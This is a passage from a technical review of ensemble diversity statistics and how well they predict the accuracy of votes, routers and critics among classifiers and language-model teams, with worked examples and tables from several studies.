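Difficulty θ resembles the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee model, except that it covers only the ensemble's own members rather than all the programs a process might produce. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate it with seven classifiers that are each right on 60 of 100 items. If all seven are right on the same items, θ is 0.240. If they are independent, it is 0.034, and if their errors are spread more evenly than by chance, it can drop to 0.004.

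In generalised diversity, p(1) is the chance that a randomly chosen member fails a randomly chosen test, and p(2) is the chance that two different randomly chosen members both fail it. The statistic is 1 if no two members ever fail together and 0 if all members always fail together. Coincident failure diversity ignores the tests that every member passes. It is 1 if exactly one member fails each remaining test and 0 if all members fail each one.

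### The same diversity, different votes

Kuncheva and Whitaker warn that a high value of the entropy measure doesn't guarantee an accurate vote. If two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, the measure is 1, its maximum, and the vote is always right. The measure is also 1 if two are always wrong and one is always right, but then the vote is always wrong.

Those two ensembles differ in average accuracy, but holding it fixed does not solve the problem. The two invented ensembles below each have three members, and every member passes six of ten tests. When members disagree on a test, a single member passes in one ensemble and a single member fails in the other.

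| Number of tests | Lone passes | Lone failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 4 | 2 |
| Two pass, one fails | 0 | 6 |
| One passes, two fail | 6 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 2 |
| Majority passes | 4 | 8 |
| At least one passes | 10 | 8 |

If the members have equal shares of the lone passes in one ensemble and the lone failures in the other, every pair in both ensembles has a = 4 and b = c = d = 2. All four pairwise statistics are therefore the same for both ensembles, with Q at 1/3 and double-fault at 0.2. Of the other six statistics, only coincident failure diversity differs, at 0.50 for the lone-pass ensemble and 0.75 for the lone-failure ensemble. Yet the majority is right on 40 per cent of the tests in the lone-pass ensemble and 80 per cent in the lone-failure ensemble.

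A vote works better when members fail one at a time, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. A perfect critic can recognise a sound plan, so only one member needs to produce one. An office with such a critic would do better with the ensemble that has lone passes, because it would succeed in all ten tests instead of eight. Coincident failure diversity therefore ranks the two ensembles correctly for a vote but wrongly for a perfect critic.

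### Four experiments

In their first experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker simulated ensembles of three, five or nine classifiers, each right on about 60 or 70 per cent of 1,000 items. They aimed for the same Q in every pair within an ensemble and covered the range of possible Q values roughly evenly. Under these conditions, the rank correlation between each statistic and the vote's improvement over the best member was at least 0.93, ignoring sign. The statistics also agreed closely with one another. The worst votes came from classifiers that were positively related but not identical, as in the ensemble with lone passes. When classifiers are identical, their vote matches each member.

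In the second experiment, the researchers listed all 563 possible ensembles of three classifiers that are each right on exactly 18 of 30 items. The correlation with vote accuracy weakened to 0.74 for coincident failure diversity and −0.51 for Q. For the other eight statistics, its absolute value was 0.52. One ensemble had an average Q of −0.16, which indicates more diversity than independent classifiers would have, but its vote was right on only 57 per cent of the items, while each member was right on 60 per cent.

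Kuncheva and Whitaker attribute the weaker correlations to differences between pairs. In that ensemble, one pair has a Q of 0.75 and the others have −0.72 and −0.50, differences that are lost in the average. This cannot be the whole explanation, because all pairs are alike in the ensembles with lone passes and lone failures. For each statistic, they did find a threshold of diversity beyond which the vote always beat its members, but moderate diversity was not a reliable sign that it would.

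The remaining experiments used trained classifiers. The third used ten measurements of breast tumours from 569 patients. The measurements were divided among three classifiers in every way that two sets of group sizes allowed, and each division was tried with two types of classifier. Among the resulting 14,700 ensembles, no statistic had a correlation above 0.38 with the vote's improvement over the best member.

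In the fourth, each ensemble had nine classifiers, and the data were speech sounds or artificial points in a plane. Some ensembles used bagging, which trains each member on a different random sample of the training data, and others used linear classifiers with random coefficients. The correlation between diversity and ensemble accuracy averaged only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the data and method, but it reached −0.95 for the double-fault statistic when bagged neural networks decided by majority vote. Among ensembles whose members had similar average accuracy, those with a lower Q did not clearly vote better.

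The statistics had an advantage in both experiments with trained classifiers, because the researchers calculated diversity and accuracy on the same test items.

Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that building diverse classifiers is a sound aim, but that measuring diversity well enough to build better ensembles remained an unsolved problem. They acknowledged that voting brought little improvement on the tumour data, which left little for any statistic to detect, but added that practical problems are probably similar. They still recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and has a clear value for independence, although it had the weakest correlation with the majority vote's results in the second and third experiments.

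### Double-fault, difficulty and accuracy

Shipp and Kuncheva (2002), in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, had already compared the ten statistics with the accuracy of ten ways of combining classifiers. They used the same design on the tumour data and added 560 ensembles for predicting diabetes. The table shows their majority voting results beside those from Kuncheva and Whitaker's third experiment. For ensembles with three members, the entropy measure and the Kohavi–Wolpert variance give the same correlations as disagreement.

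| Correlation with | Improvement over best member, tumours (2003) | Vote accuracy, tumours (2002) | Vote accuracy, diabetes (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Correlation ρ | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Disagreement | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Double-fault | 0.18 | −0.42 | −0.57 |
| Interrater agreement κ | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Difficulty θ | 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.42 |
| Generalised diversity | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
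| Coincident failure diversity | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Only double-fault and difficulty had correlations beyond 0.3 with vote accuracy on both data sets. Shipp and Kuncheva suspected that these two statistics partly measure accuracy as well as diversity. The 2003 results support that suspicion, because both correlations change sign when the outcome is improvement over the best member. An ensemble of weak classifiers has many double faults and an inaccurate vote, but it also has more room to improve on its best member, which would explain the change of sign.

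They advised calculating the accuracy of the vote directly instead of estimating it from diversity. The same applies to plans. If a reviewer already has the failure vectors, counting the scenarios in which every plan fails is simpler and more directly useful than computing any of the ten statistics.

One of the ten combination methods was an imaginary oracle that is right whenever at least one member is right, as a perfect critic would be. Shipp and Kuncheva report that its accuracy correlated more strongly with every diversity statistic than the accuracy of any real combination method did, though they give no figures. The statistics may therefore be more informative when a very good critic picks from a pool of plans than when the plans are put to a vote.

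### Why maximising diversity fails

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006) showed in *An analysis of diversity measures* that six of the statistics contain the same two quantities, the average failure rate q and the sum of f² over all tests. The six are disagreement, double-fault, the Kohavi–Wolpert variance, κ, difficulty and generalised diversity.

For disagreement, the derivation is short. A test that f members fail and L − f members pass produces f(L − f) disagreeing pairs. Dividing the total by the number of pairs and tests gives

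disagreement = [2 / (TL(L − 1))] × Σ f(L − f) = 2Lq / (L − 1) − [2 / (TL(L − 1))] × Σ f²

because Σ f = TLq. For the three office plans, Σ f² is 18, and the formula gives 4/3 − 1 = 1/3, the average of their pairwise disagreements. If q is fixed, all six statistics depend only on Σ f² and rank ensembles in the same order. That explains why so many of them had identical correlations when Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ensembles.

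With q fixed, Σ f² is smallest, and diversity greatest, when the same number of members, f = Lq, fail each test. This can make the majority vote always right or always wrong, depending on q. If five members each fail 40 per cent of the tests, then at maximum diversity exactly two fail each test, and the vote is always right. If they each fail 60 per cent, three fail each test, and the vote is always wrong.

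Tang and colleagues use the margin to explain why diversity helps. The margin is the share of members that are right on an item minus the share that are wrong. Earlier theory linked a larger minimum margin on the training items to a better guarantee of accuracy on new ones. For a given average accuracy, maximum diversity gives the largest possible minimum margin, but it is usually impossible to achieve. For example, three members with a failure rate of 40 per cent would need exactly 1.2 failures on every item, and the number of failures on an item must be whole.

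When diversity is below its maximum, a more diverse ensemble can have a smaller minimum margin. Suppose two ensembles of five members each face six tests. The numbers of members that fail each test are 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 in the first ensemble and 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the second. Both have nine failures in total, but Σ f² is 27 for the first and 21 for the second, so the second is more diverse. Yet its minimum margin is −0.6, compared with −0.2 for the first. The minimum margin can also be a poor guide to the vote, because the second ensemble's vote fails only one test while the first's fails three.

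The researchers also tried selecting classifiers by diversity on 11 data sets. For each, they trained 300 classifiers, started with the one that made the fewest training errors, and kept adding the classifier that raised the chosen statistic most until they had 150. They repeated this for 100 random splits of the data into training and test items. The selected classifiers' combined vote beat single classifiers on only two data sets, by margins smaller than the standard deviation across the repetitions.

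On heart disease data, selecting classifiers by disagreement gave an error rate of 26.2 per cent, against 16.4 per cent for a single classifier of the same type. Selecting by double-fault gave 16.5 per cent, and did better than disagreement on ten of the 11 data sets. The test was severe because the procedure ignored accuracy after choosing the first classifier. Adding a classifier that is wrong where the others are right raises disagreement, so selecting for disagreement can fill an ensemble with inaccurate classifiers. Tang and colleagues still consider the statistics good enough for generating varied classifiers or displaying how classifiers relate, but not for selecting them.

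### Diversity as one term in the error

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, took a different approach and derived diversity from the loss, the rule that scores an error. The simplest case is a numerical forecast scored by its squared error. If an ensemble averages its members' forecasts, then

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

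Suppose three people forecast that the office migration will take 8, 10 and 15 hours, and it takes 10. Their average forecast is 11, which has a squared error of 1. This equals the members' average squared error, 29/3, minus their diversity, measured as their average squared distance from 11, which is 26/3. If they had forecast 1, 10 and 22 hours, the average would still be 11 and its squared error 1, but the members' average squared error would be 75 and their diversity 74. The ensemble would be no more accurate, because the extra spread would increase the members' average squared error by as much as it increased diversity.

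Averaging over the training sets that the members might have had, and leaving out unavoidable noise, Wood and colleagues obtain

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the error of a member's typical answer, and variance measures how much its answers change with the training data. The formula holds for several kinds of loss, but each requires its own way of combining the members and has its own definition of diversity. Greater diversity lowers the loss only if average bias and variance stay the same, so Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximising diversity.

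No formula of this kind exists for answers scored as right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever rule combines the answers, the effect of diversity then depends on what the right answers are. For problems with two possible answers, they restate an earlier result that separates good diversity from bad:

error of the vote = average error of the members − good diversity + bad diversity

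Good diversity is the share of members outvoted by a correct majority, averaged over all tests, and bad diversity is the share outvoted by a wrong majority, averaged the same way. The vote's error is the members' average error minus good diversity plus bad diversity. In the ensemble with lone failures, one member in three is wrong and outvoted on six of the ten tests, so good diversity is 0.2 and the vote's error is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In the ensemble with lone passes, the outvoted members are right, so bad diversity is 0.2 and the vote's error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

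*A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* (Durrant and Lim, 2020) reports extensive experiments that contradict the earlier finding of no clear link between common diversity statistics and ensemble accuracy. *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (Bian and Chen, 2019) found that more diversity was effective at reducing errors on new items only within certain ranges. However, its diversity measure is the members' average error minus the ensemble's error. This is the ensemble's improvement over its average member, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the ensemble's error.

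Wood and colleagues also explain when a strong correlation should appear. In this experiment, each member gave a probability for every class, and the ensemble combined these with a geometric mean instead of a vote. They measured diversity on one set of data and the ensemble's improvement over its average member on another. As they added members to ensembles of neural networks or decision trees, diversity accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in improvement. Adding members leaves average bias and variance unchanged, so diversity was the only term that changed. Because diversity and improvement both grow with ensemble size, the result is weaker support for using diversity to choose between ensembles of the same size.

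When the researchers kept the number of trees at ten and varied their depth, the variation accounted for by diversity fell to 59 per cent, because deeper trees also differ in bias and variance. Similarly, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of large ones but made more errors, because the small networks were individually weaker.

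## Diversity statistics for language models after controlling for accuracy

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested five diversity statistics on teams of language models, before and after controlling for the models' accuracy.

Thirty models answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The models' accuracy ranged from 49 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) to 85 per cent (Qwen3.6 Plus). Kim kept the 356 questions for which a program could extract an answer from every model, then formed every possible team of two, three or four models, 31,900 in total. A second run used 29 models and 338 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

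The audit compares each team with its best member in two ways:

majority-vote gain = accuracy of the vote − accuracy of the best member

oracle gain = share of questions that at least one member gets right − accuracy of the best member

Oracle gain was positive in every team, which means that other members correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the vote beat the best member in only 9.98 per cent of the 4,060 teams of three. The figure for all team sizes is 1.27 per cent, but it is less informative because a vote counted as correct only if more than half of the members were right. Under that rule, a team of two can never beat its best member, and a two-two split in a team of four counts as wrong. When the most common answer wins instead, 4.52 per cent of the teams of four beat their best member.

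Choosing a team's best member on the same questions used to compare it with the team's vote also gives that member an unfair advantage, because it may have scored highest partly by luck. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote did better in 18.71 per cent of the teams of three.

Other tests show a similar gap between how often at least one model in a team is right and how often the team's vote is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. A vote can slightly beat the best single model if the team includes only the strongest models. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, a vote of the top three models matched the best one at 90.0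 per cent, and votes of the top five and top seven reached 91.1. That study picked the models and scored the votes on the same questions.

### Five statistics and one identity

Two of the five statistics are disagreement and double-fault. A third, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one member of a pair gets wrong. Error-set overlap (the Jaccard index) is the number of questions both members get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. For larger teams, each of these is an average over all pairs.

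The fifth statistic, focal diversity, takes one member at a time and looks only at the questions that this member gets wrong. If F of the team's k members are wrong on a question, then

focal score of a member = 1 − [average of F(F − 1) / (k(k − 1))] ÷ [average of F / k]

Both averages cover only that member's errors, and the team's focal diversity is the mean of its members' scores. For the office plans, A and B each score 0.29 and C scores 0.25, so the team scores 0.27. Generalised diversity uses the same ratio over all tests at once and gives 0.38. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that focal diversity correlated highly with ensemble performance on four benchmarks. A high correlation with performance is easier to achieve than one with gain over the best member, because a team of strong models performs well even if voting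 adds nothing.

Disagreement and double-fault are tied to accuracy by a simple identity. On a question that both members of a pair get wrong, their average error is 1. On a question that exactly one gets wrong, it is 1/2. Averaging over all questions gives

mean error = double-fault + ½ × disagreement

The identity also holds for larger teams, because every member belongs to the same number of pairs. The table checks it for two models that each get three of ten questions wrong:

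| Questions both get wrong | Double-fault | Disagreement | Double-fault + ½ disagreement | Strict diversity | Error-set overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

At a fixed mean accuracy, disagreement falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 rise in double-fault. Each can be calculated from the other, so they are not separate signals. Strict diversity is the sum of the two, so it adds no information either. A linear regression that includes mean accuracy, disagreement and double-fault therefore has no unique solution, because the same effect could be attributed to any of them.

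### Removing the effect of accuracy

Suppose three strong teams have disagreements of 10, 12 and 14 per cent and vote gains of −2, −1 and 0 percentage points. Three weak teams have disagreements of 30, 32 and 34 per cent and vote gains of −12, −11 and −10 points. Within each group, teams that disagree more have higher vote gains. But across all six teams the rank correlation is −0.54, because the weak teams disagree more and have lower vote gains.

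Partial rank correlation separates these two effects. Kim replaced every value with its rank among the teams, then used linear regression to predict each team's rank on a statistic from the ranks of its best and mean accuracy. The difference between the actual and predicted rank is the part of the rank that accuracy does not explain. Kim did the same for vote gain and correlated the two sets of differences. In the invented example, controlling for whether a team is strong or weak changes the correlation from −0.54 to +1.

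These are the results for teams of three on MMLU-Pro. The second column gives the share of variation in a statistic's ranks that best and mean accuracy account for.

| Statistic | Explained by accuracy | Raw correlation with vote gain | Controlling for best accuracy | Controlling for best and mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | 98.9% | −0.650 | −0.799 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | 92.2% | −0.667 | −0.742 | +0.292 |
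| Double-fault | 85.7% | −0.449 | −0.815 | −0.432 |
| Error-set overlap | 56.4% | +0.537 | +0.530 | −0.226 |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | −0.537 | −0.532 | +0.049 |

Accuracy largely explains why, in the raw correlations, diversity appears to harm a vote and shared errors appear to help it. A team with weak members has more disagreement, and its weak members can outvote the strong one. After the full control, the correlation for disagreement changes from −0.667 to +0.292, while the correlation for double-fault barely changes, from −0.449 to −0.432.

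The identity is an exact linear relationship between the original values, but converting them to ranks makes the relationship nonlinear. The two controlled values are therefore not exact opposites, even though the identity might suggest they should be.

The positive values for strict diversity and disagreement are not robust. When Kim replaced the linear control with one that sorts teams into tenths by accuracy, strict diversity fell from +0.339 to +0.092. In a smaller pool of 16 models with 451 usable questions, it was about zero even with the linear control. Focal diversity was less closely related to accuracy than the others, but after control it had little relationship with vote gain in teams of three, and the relationship turned negative (−0.138) in teams of four. Double-fault stayed negative under every control.

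### Why co-failure remains

Part of the surviving relationship between double-fault and vote gain is arithmetic. A vote of three fails if two or three members are wrong. A question that exactly two members get wrong adds a double fault to one of the three pairs, and a question that all three get wrong adds one to every pair. It follows that

error of the vote = 3 × double-fault − 2 × share of questions that all three get wrong

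Vote gain is the best member's error minus the vote's error. If two teams have equally good best members, the one with more double faults therefore has the lower gain, unless it also has enough extra questions that all three members get wrong. This explains why the correlation is as strong as −0.815 when only the best member's accuracy is fixed. Kim also considers the negative correlation unsurprising.

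In a harder test, Kim computed double-fault on half the questions and used it to predict which teams of three would beat their best member when voting on the other half. The AUC was 0.597, meaning that a randomly chosen winning team had a 59.7% chance of having a lower double-fault score than a randomly chosen losing team. Guessing would give 50%. Kim did not adjust double-fault for accuracy in this test, so a score combining the two might do better.

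The relationship was also weakest on hard questions. Kim used 15 models to sort the questions by difficulty and formed teams from the other 15, so that the models whose votes were scored did not also determine difficulty. In two random splits, the controlled correlation was between −0.75 and −0.86 on easy and medium questions but only −0.22 and −0.18 on hard ones, where vote gains varied little. A backup is most useful on tasks a good proposer is likely to get wrong, so this limits how useful double-fault is for choosing proposers.

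Each model belongs to 406 of the 4,060 teams of three, so the teams are far from independent and provide less evidence than their number would if they were independent. Kim therefore gave no significance tests for them and instead recalculated the correlation on random selections of models. For double-fault, 95 per cent of the results fell between −0.54 and −0.19 in teams of three, but in teams of four the range included zero. The correlation was close to zero (−0.04) among nine models from Chinese developers and stronger (−0.553) on TruthfulQA.

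The 144 MMLU-Pro questions that Kim dropped were harder than the rest, with a mean accuracy of 66 per cent compared with 79 per cent for those kept. Dropping them therefore favoured the conditions in which double-fault works best. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Kim describes the analysis as exploratory. It covers only multiple-choice questions and equally weighted votes. These limits do not affect the accuracy identity, which is algebraic, but they make the size of the remaining correlation uncertain.

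### Questions that every model gets wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) studied the most that any selection method could gain. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, a method that returns one of the models' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. This limit, called the co-failure ceiling, applies to majority votes and to routers, which choose a model to answer each question.

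On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 problems. A selector that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one would therefore have scored 94.8 per cent, 11.2 percentage points above the best single model's 83.6.

Pairwise statistics cannot determine this ceiling for three or more models. For example, the ensembles with lone passes and lone failures have the same pairwise statistics but different ceilings. Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1 per cent of the problems, but they actually did on 5.2 per cent. The gap narrowed in smaller random groups of models and disappeared for pairs.

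This result is compatible with the audit, even though the share of questions that all members get wrong had a controlled correlation of only −0.101 with vote gain there. Two wrong members are enough to make a vote of three fail, but a perfect selector fails only when all three are wrong. Double-fault is therefore the more relevant statistic for a vote, and β is more relevant for a selector.

Multiple-choice questions also make the ceiling look higher than it would be for plans. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58 per cent of the time, and a correct guess raises oracle gain just as knowledge would. Chen asked models 79 science questions from GPQA-Diamond with and without the answer options. The number of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero with the options to ten without them, and the models' average accuracy fell from 66 to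 51 per cent. A panel of five models graded the open answers. Ten failures are too few to estimate the failure rate β precisely, and its 95 per cent interval is 6 to 22 per cent. A proposer writing a plan has no list of options to guess from, so Kim's finding that every team had some oracle gain may not carry over to plans.

Chen's voting results support the audit. Across all 455 teams of three from a pool of 15 models, a team's vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below its best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests. Diversity helped when accuracy was similar. Among six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 per cent, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. Chen found this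 benefit in only one setting and describes the mechanism as supported, not established.

### Rescue, damage and the accuracy gap

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, built accuracy into the measure of dependence itself. Suppose a stronger model is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker one on 70, and both are right on 62. The weaker model can rescue 8 questions that the stronger one gets wrong. It can also damage 18 that the stronger one gets right. The difference is always the accuracy gap:

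damage opportunities = rescue opportunities + accuracy gap

Here that is 18 = 8 + 10. A weaker partner therefore always creates more chances to harm than to help, however different its errors are.

The ordinary correlation between the two models' results is 0.33 in this example. It could not exceed 0.76 even if every question that the weaker model answers correctly were also one that the stronger model answers correctly, because their accuracies differ. Ali divides the correlation by this maximum to get an accuracy-adjusted correlation, here 0.43. The share of rescue opportunities is then

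rescue = q × (1 − p) × (1 − adjusted correlation)

where p and q are the accuracies of the stronger and weaker model. Independent models would have 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 rescues per 100 questions, and multiplying by 0.57 gives the actual 8. A perfect selector would gain exactly those 8 points.

Ali tested the idea on all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models. Each model answered every question 24 times, and each pair's vote gave 60 per cent of the weight to the stronger model. The test set had 3,000 questions from the science benchmark SuperGPQA, 198 from GPQA Diamond, and 98 digital-forensics questions that the models investigated with software tools. The table shows how much of the variation in vote gain each quantity accounted for.

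| Quantity | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Adjusted correlation | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Accuracy gap | 56% | 18% | 68% |
| Ali's combined score | 71% | 28% | 73% |

The combined score uses both accuracies and the adjusted correlation, with two constants that Ali estimated on SuperGPQA and kept for the other tests. Like Kim's results, the table shows that a dependence statistic can be almost useless until it is adjusted for accuracy. It also shows that, on the forensic questions, the accuracy gap alone accounted for nearly as much as the combined score.

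In random splits of SuperGPQA, Ali's combined score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with vote gain on questions not used to calculate it, which is much better than Kim's AUC of 0.597 might suggest. The two results are compatible because Kim used double-fault alone to predict a rare event, while Ali ranked pairs of models with a score that included accuracy. Ali's 45 pairs also come from only ten models.

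When each model answered every question twice, estimating the vote directly ranked the pairs even better than the combined score did, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.73. With only one answer from each model, the stronger model's answer always wins the weighted vote, so the vote can't be estimated directly and the combined score remains useful.

### Effective ensemble size

Another way to express shared errors is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to model judges, which read two responses and choose the better one. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

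effective size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula for effective size comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but averaging correlated errors reduces it less. The effective size is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.206, so their effective size was 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for raw errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance, which is generally not true when judges differ in accuracy.

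A larger effective size does not mean a more accurate vote. These results are for 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with a known better response in each pair:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective size | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
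| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges by this formula, yet their vote was the most accurate. Ties, which counted as errors, lowered the first panel's score but affected only 13 per cent of the pairs. The comparison supports Kim's warning against crediting diversity without controlling for accuracy. It also shows that using models from three companies does not ensure independent errors.

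The formula's result can even move in the wrong direction. To simulate a group of judges failing together, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20 per cent of the pairs in another dataset, choosing pairs where judges biased by the order of the responses already supported the worse one. The effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the share of strong-majority decisions that were correct fell to 79 per cent. A single average hid this group, just as an average Q hid differences between pairs of classifiers.

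A panel can still be useful when its effective size is small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations had an effective size of about 2.6, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the effective size was 2.18, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, so no vote could have corrected those errors.

### Choosing a plan instead of counting votes

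Voting works on exam answers because many models can give the same answer. Proposers seldom write identical plans, so a vote would have to be held on each decision separately, and it would favor choices that several plans share. Two of the three office plans, A and B, switch everyone at once, so a majority vote would reject plan C, even though C fails in fewer scenarios than either.

A critic that selects one plan can overrule such a majority. Ali's rescue and damage counts show how reliable the critic has to be. Suppose the two models in the example with accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent now propose plans for the same 100 tasks. On 26 tasks, only one model writes a sound plan, the stronger model on 18 and the weaker on 8. A critic that chooses correctly on 75 per cent of those tasks rescues 6 of the 8 but loses 4.5 of the 18, for a net gain of 1.5 tasks. A critic that chooses correctly on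 less than 18/26 of them, or 69 per cent, does worse than always using the stronger model.

If the proposers failed independently, there would be 14 possible rescues and 24 possible losses. The break-even point would fall to 63 per cent, and the same critic would gain 4.5 tasks. So when proposers fail together less often, the maximum possible gain rises and a mediocre critic becomes more useful. A wider accuracy gap has the opposite effect.

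Real selectors can capture far less than the full oracle gain. Chen tested four routers on the easier mix of tests, and they captured at most 9 per cent of it. One router, a language model that read each question with a description of every model's strengths, always chose the model that was best overall. The routers had to choose before seeing any answers. A critic can read the plans first, but that may not be enough. Kim cites a study of table recognition in which repeated attempts produced better candidates, but a model judge mostly failed to select them.

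Adding more critics brings back the problem of shared errors, because combining their judgments is a form of voting. If three frontier critics overlook the same assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

An exam question also corresponds to a whole planning task, not to one of the scenarios that a plan might meet. A selector can choose a different model for each question, but the office migrates only once and can use only one plan. Counting every scenario that at least one plan survives would therefore overstate what even an excellent critic could achieve, unless the critic could foresee which scenario would occur.

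## Embedding distance and compression distance as predictors of shared errors

If a distance computed from models' ordinary text predicted which models make the same mistakes, researchers could use it in place of a record of the models' failures. To test such a distance, they need a measure of shared mistakes that does not just reflect the models' accuracy.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

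Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at the questions that both models in a pair get wrong:

agreement when both err = (questions with the same wrong answer from both) ÷ (questions that both get wrong)

Agreement is measured only on questions that both models get wrong, so two strong models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, the average pair gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for random picks.

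However, random picking is too weak a baseline. Suppose one wrong option attracts 80 per cent of the models that err on a question, and the other two attract 10 per cent each. Two unrelated models that both err will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, so tempting wrong options alone could produce an average of 60 per cent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that questions differ in difficulty.

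The differences between pairs are more informative than the average. In a regression on the HuggingFace data, a shared developer added 0.066 to a pair's agreement and a shared base architecture added 0.076. On Helm, a shared developer added only 0.022 and accuracy mattered more. Two models from different developers have a predicted agreement of 0.60 if both are of average accuracy, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above it. Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the models.

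The 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* appear to agree even more. On the 305 four-option questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper gives no formula for this figure and no correction for chance. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, three models picking wrong options at random would score 63 per cent on average, and a question that only one model failed would count as full agreement.

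Some of these shared errors also provide little information about the models. Several of the hardest questions relied on a document that the models never received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models can also share errors because they tend to pick certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found that the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill followed the letter, not the question. This pattern depended on one small model among the 24, Llama-3.2-1B, so the problem is probably minor for stronger models.

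### Correcting similarity for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with an existing measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong and compares it with the share expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected), where expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

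Here a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get the maximum score of 1.

Goel and colleagues' replacement, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), keeps the outer formula and changes both of its parts:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o

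expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

The first model gives option o a probability of p₁(o) and gives the correct option an average probability of m₁. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, the option it chose counts as having probability 1.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The measures then depend on how many of those 15 wrong answers match:

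| Matching wrong answers | Agreement when both err | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

CAPA is still slightly positive in the last row because the models are right together on 55 questions, and chance would give 49.

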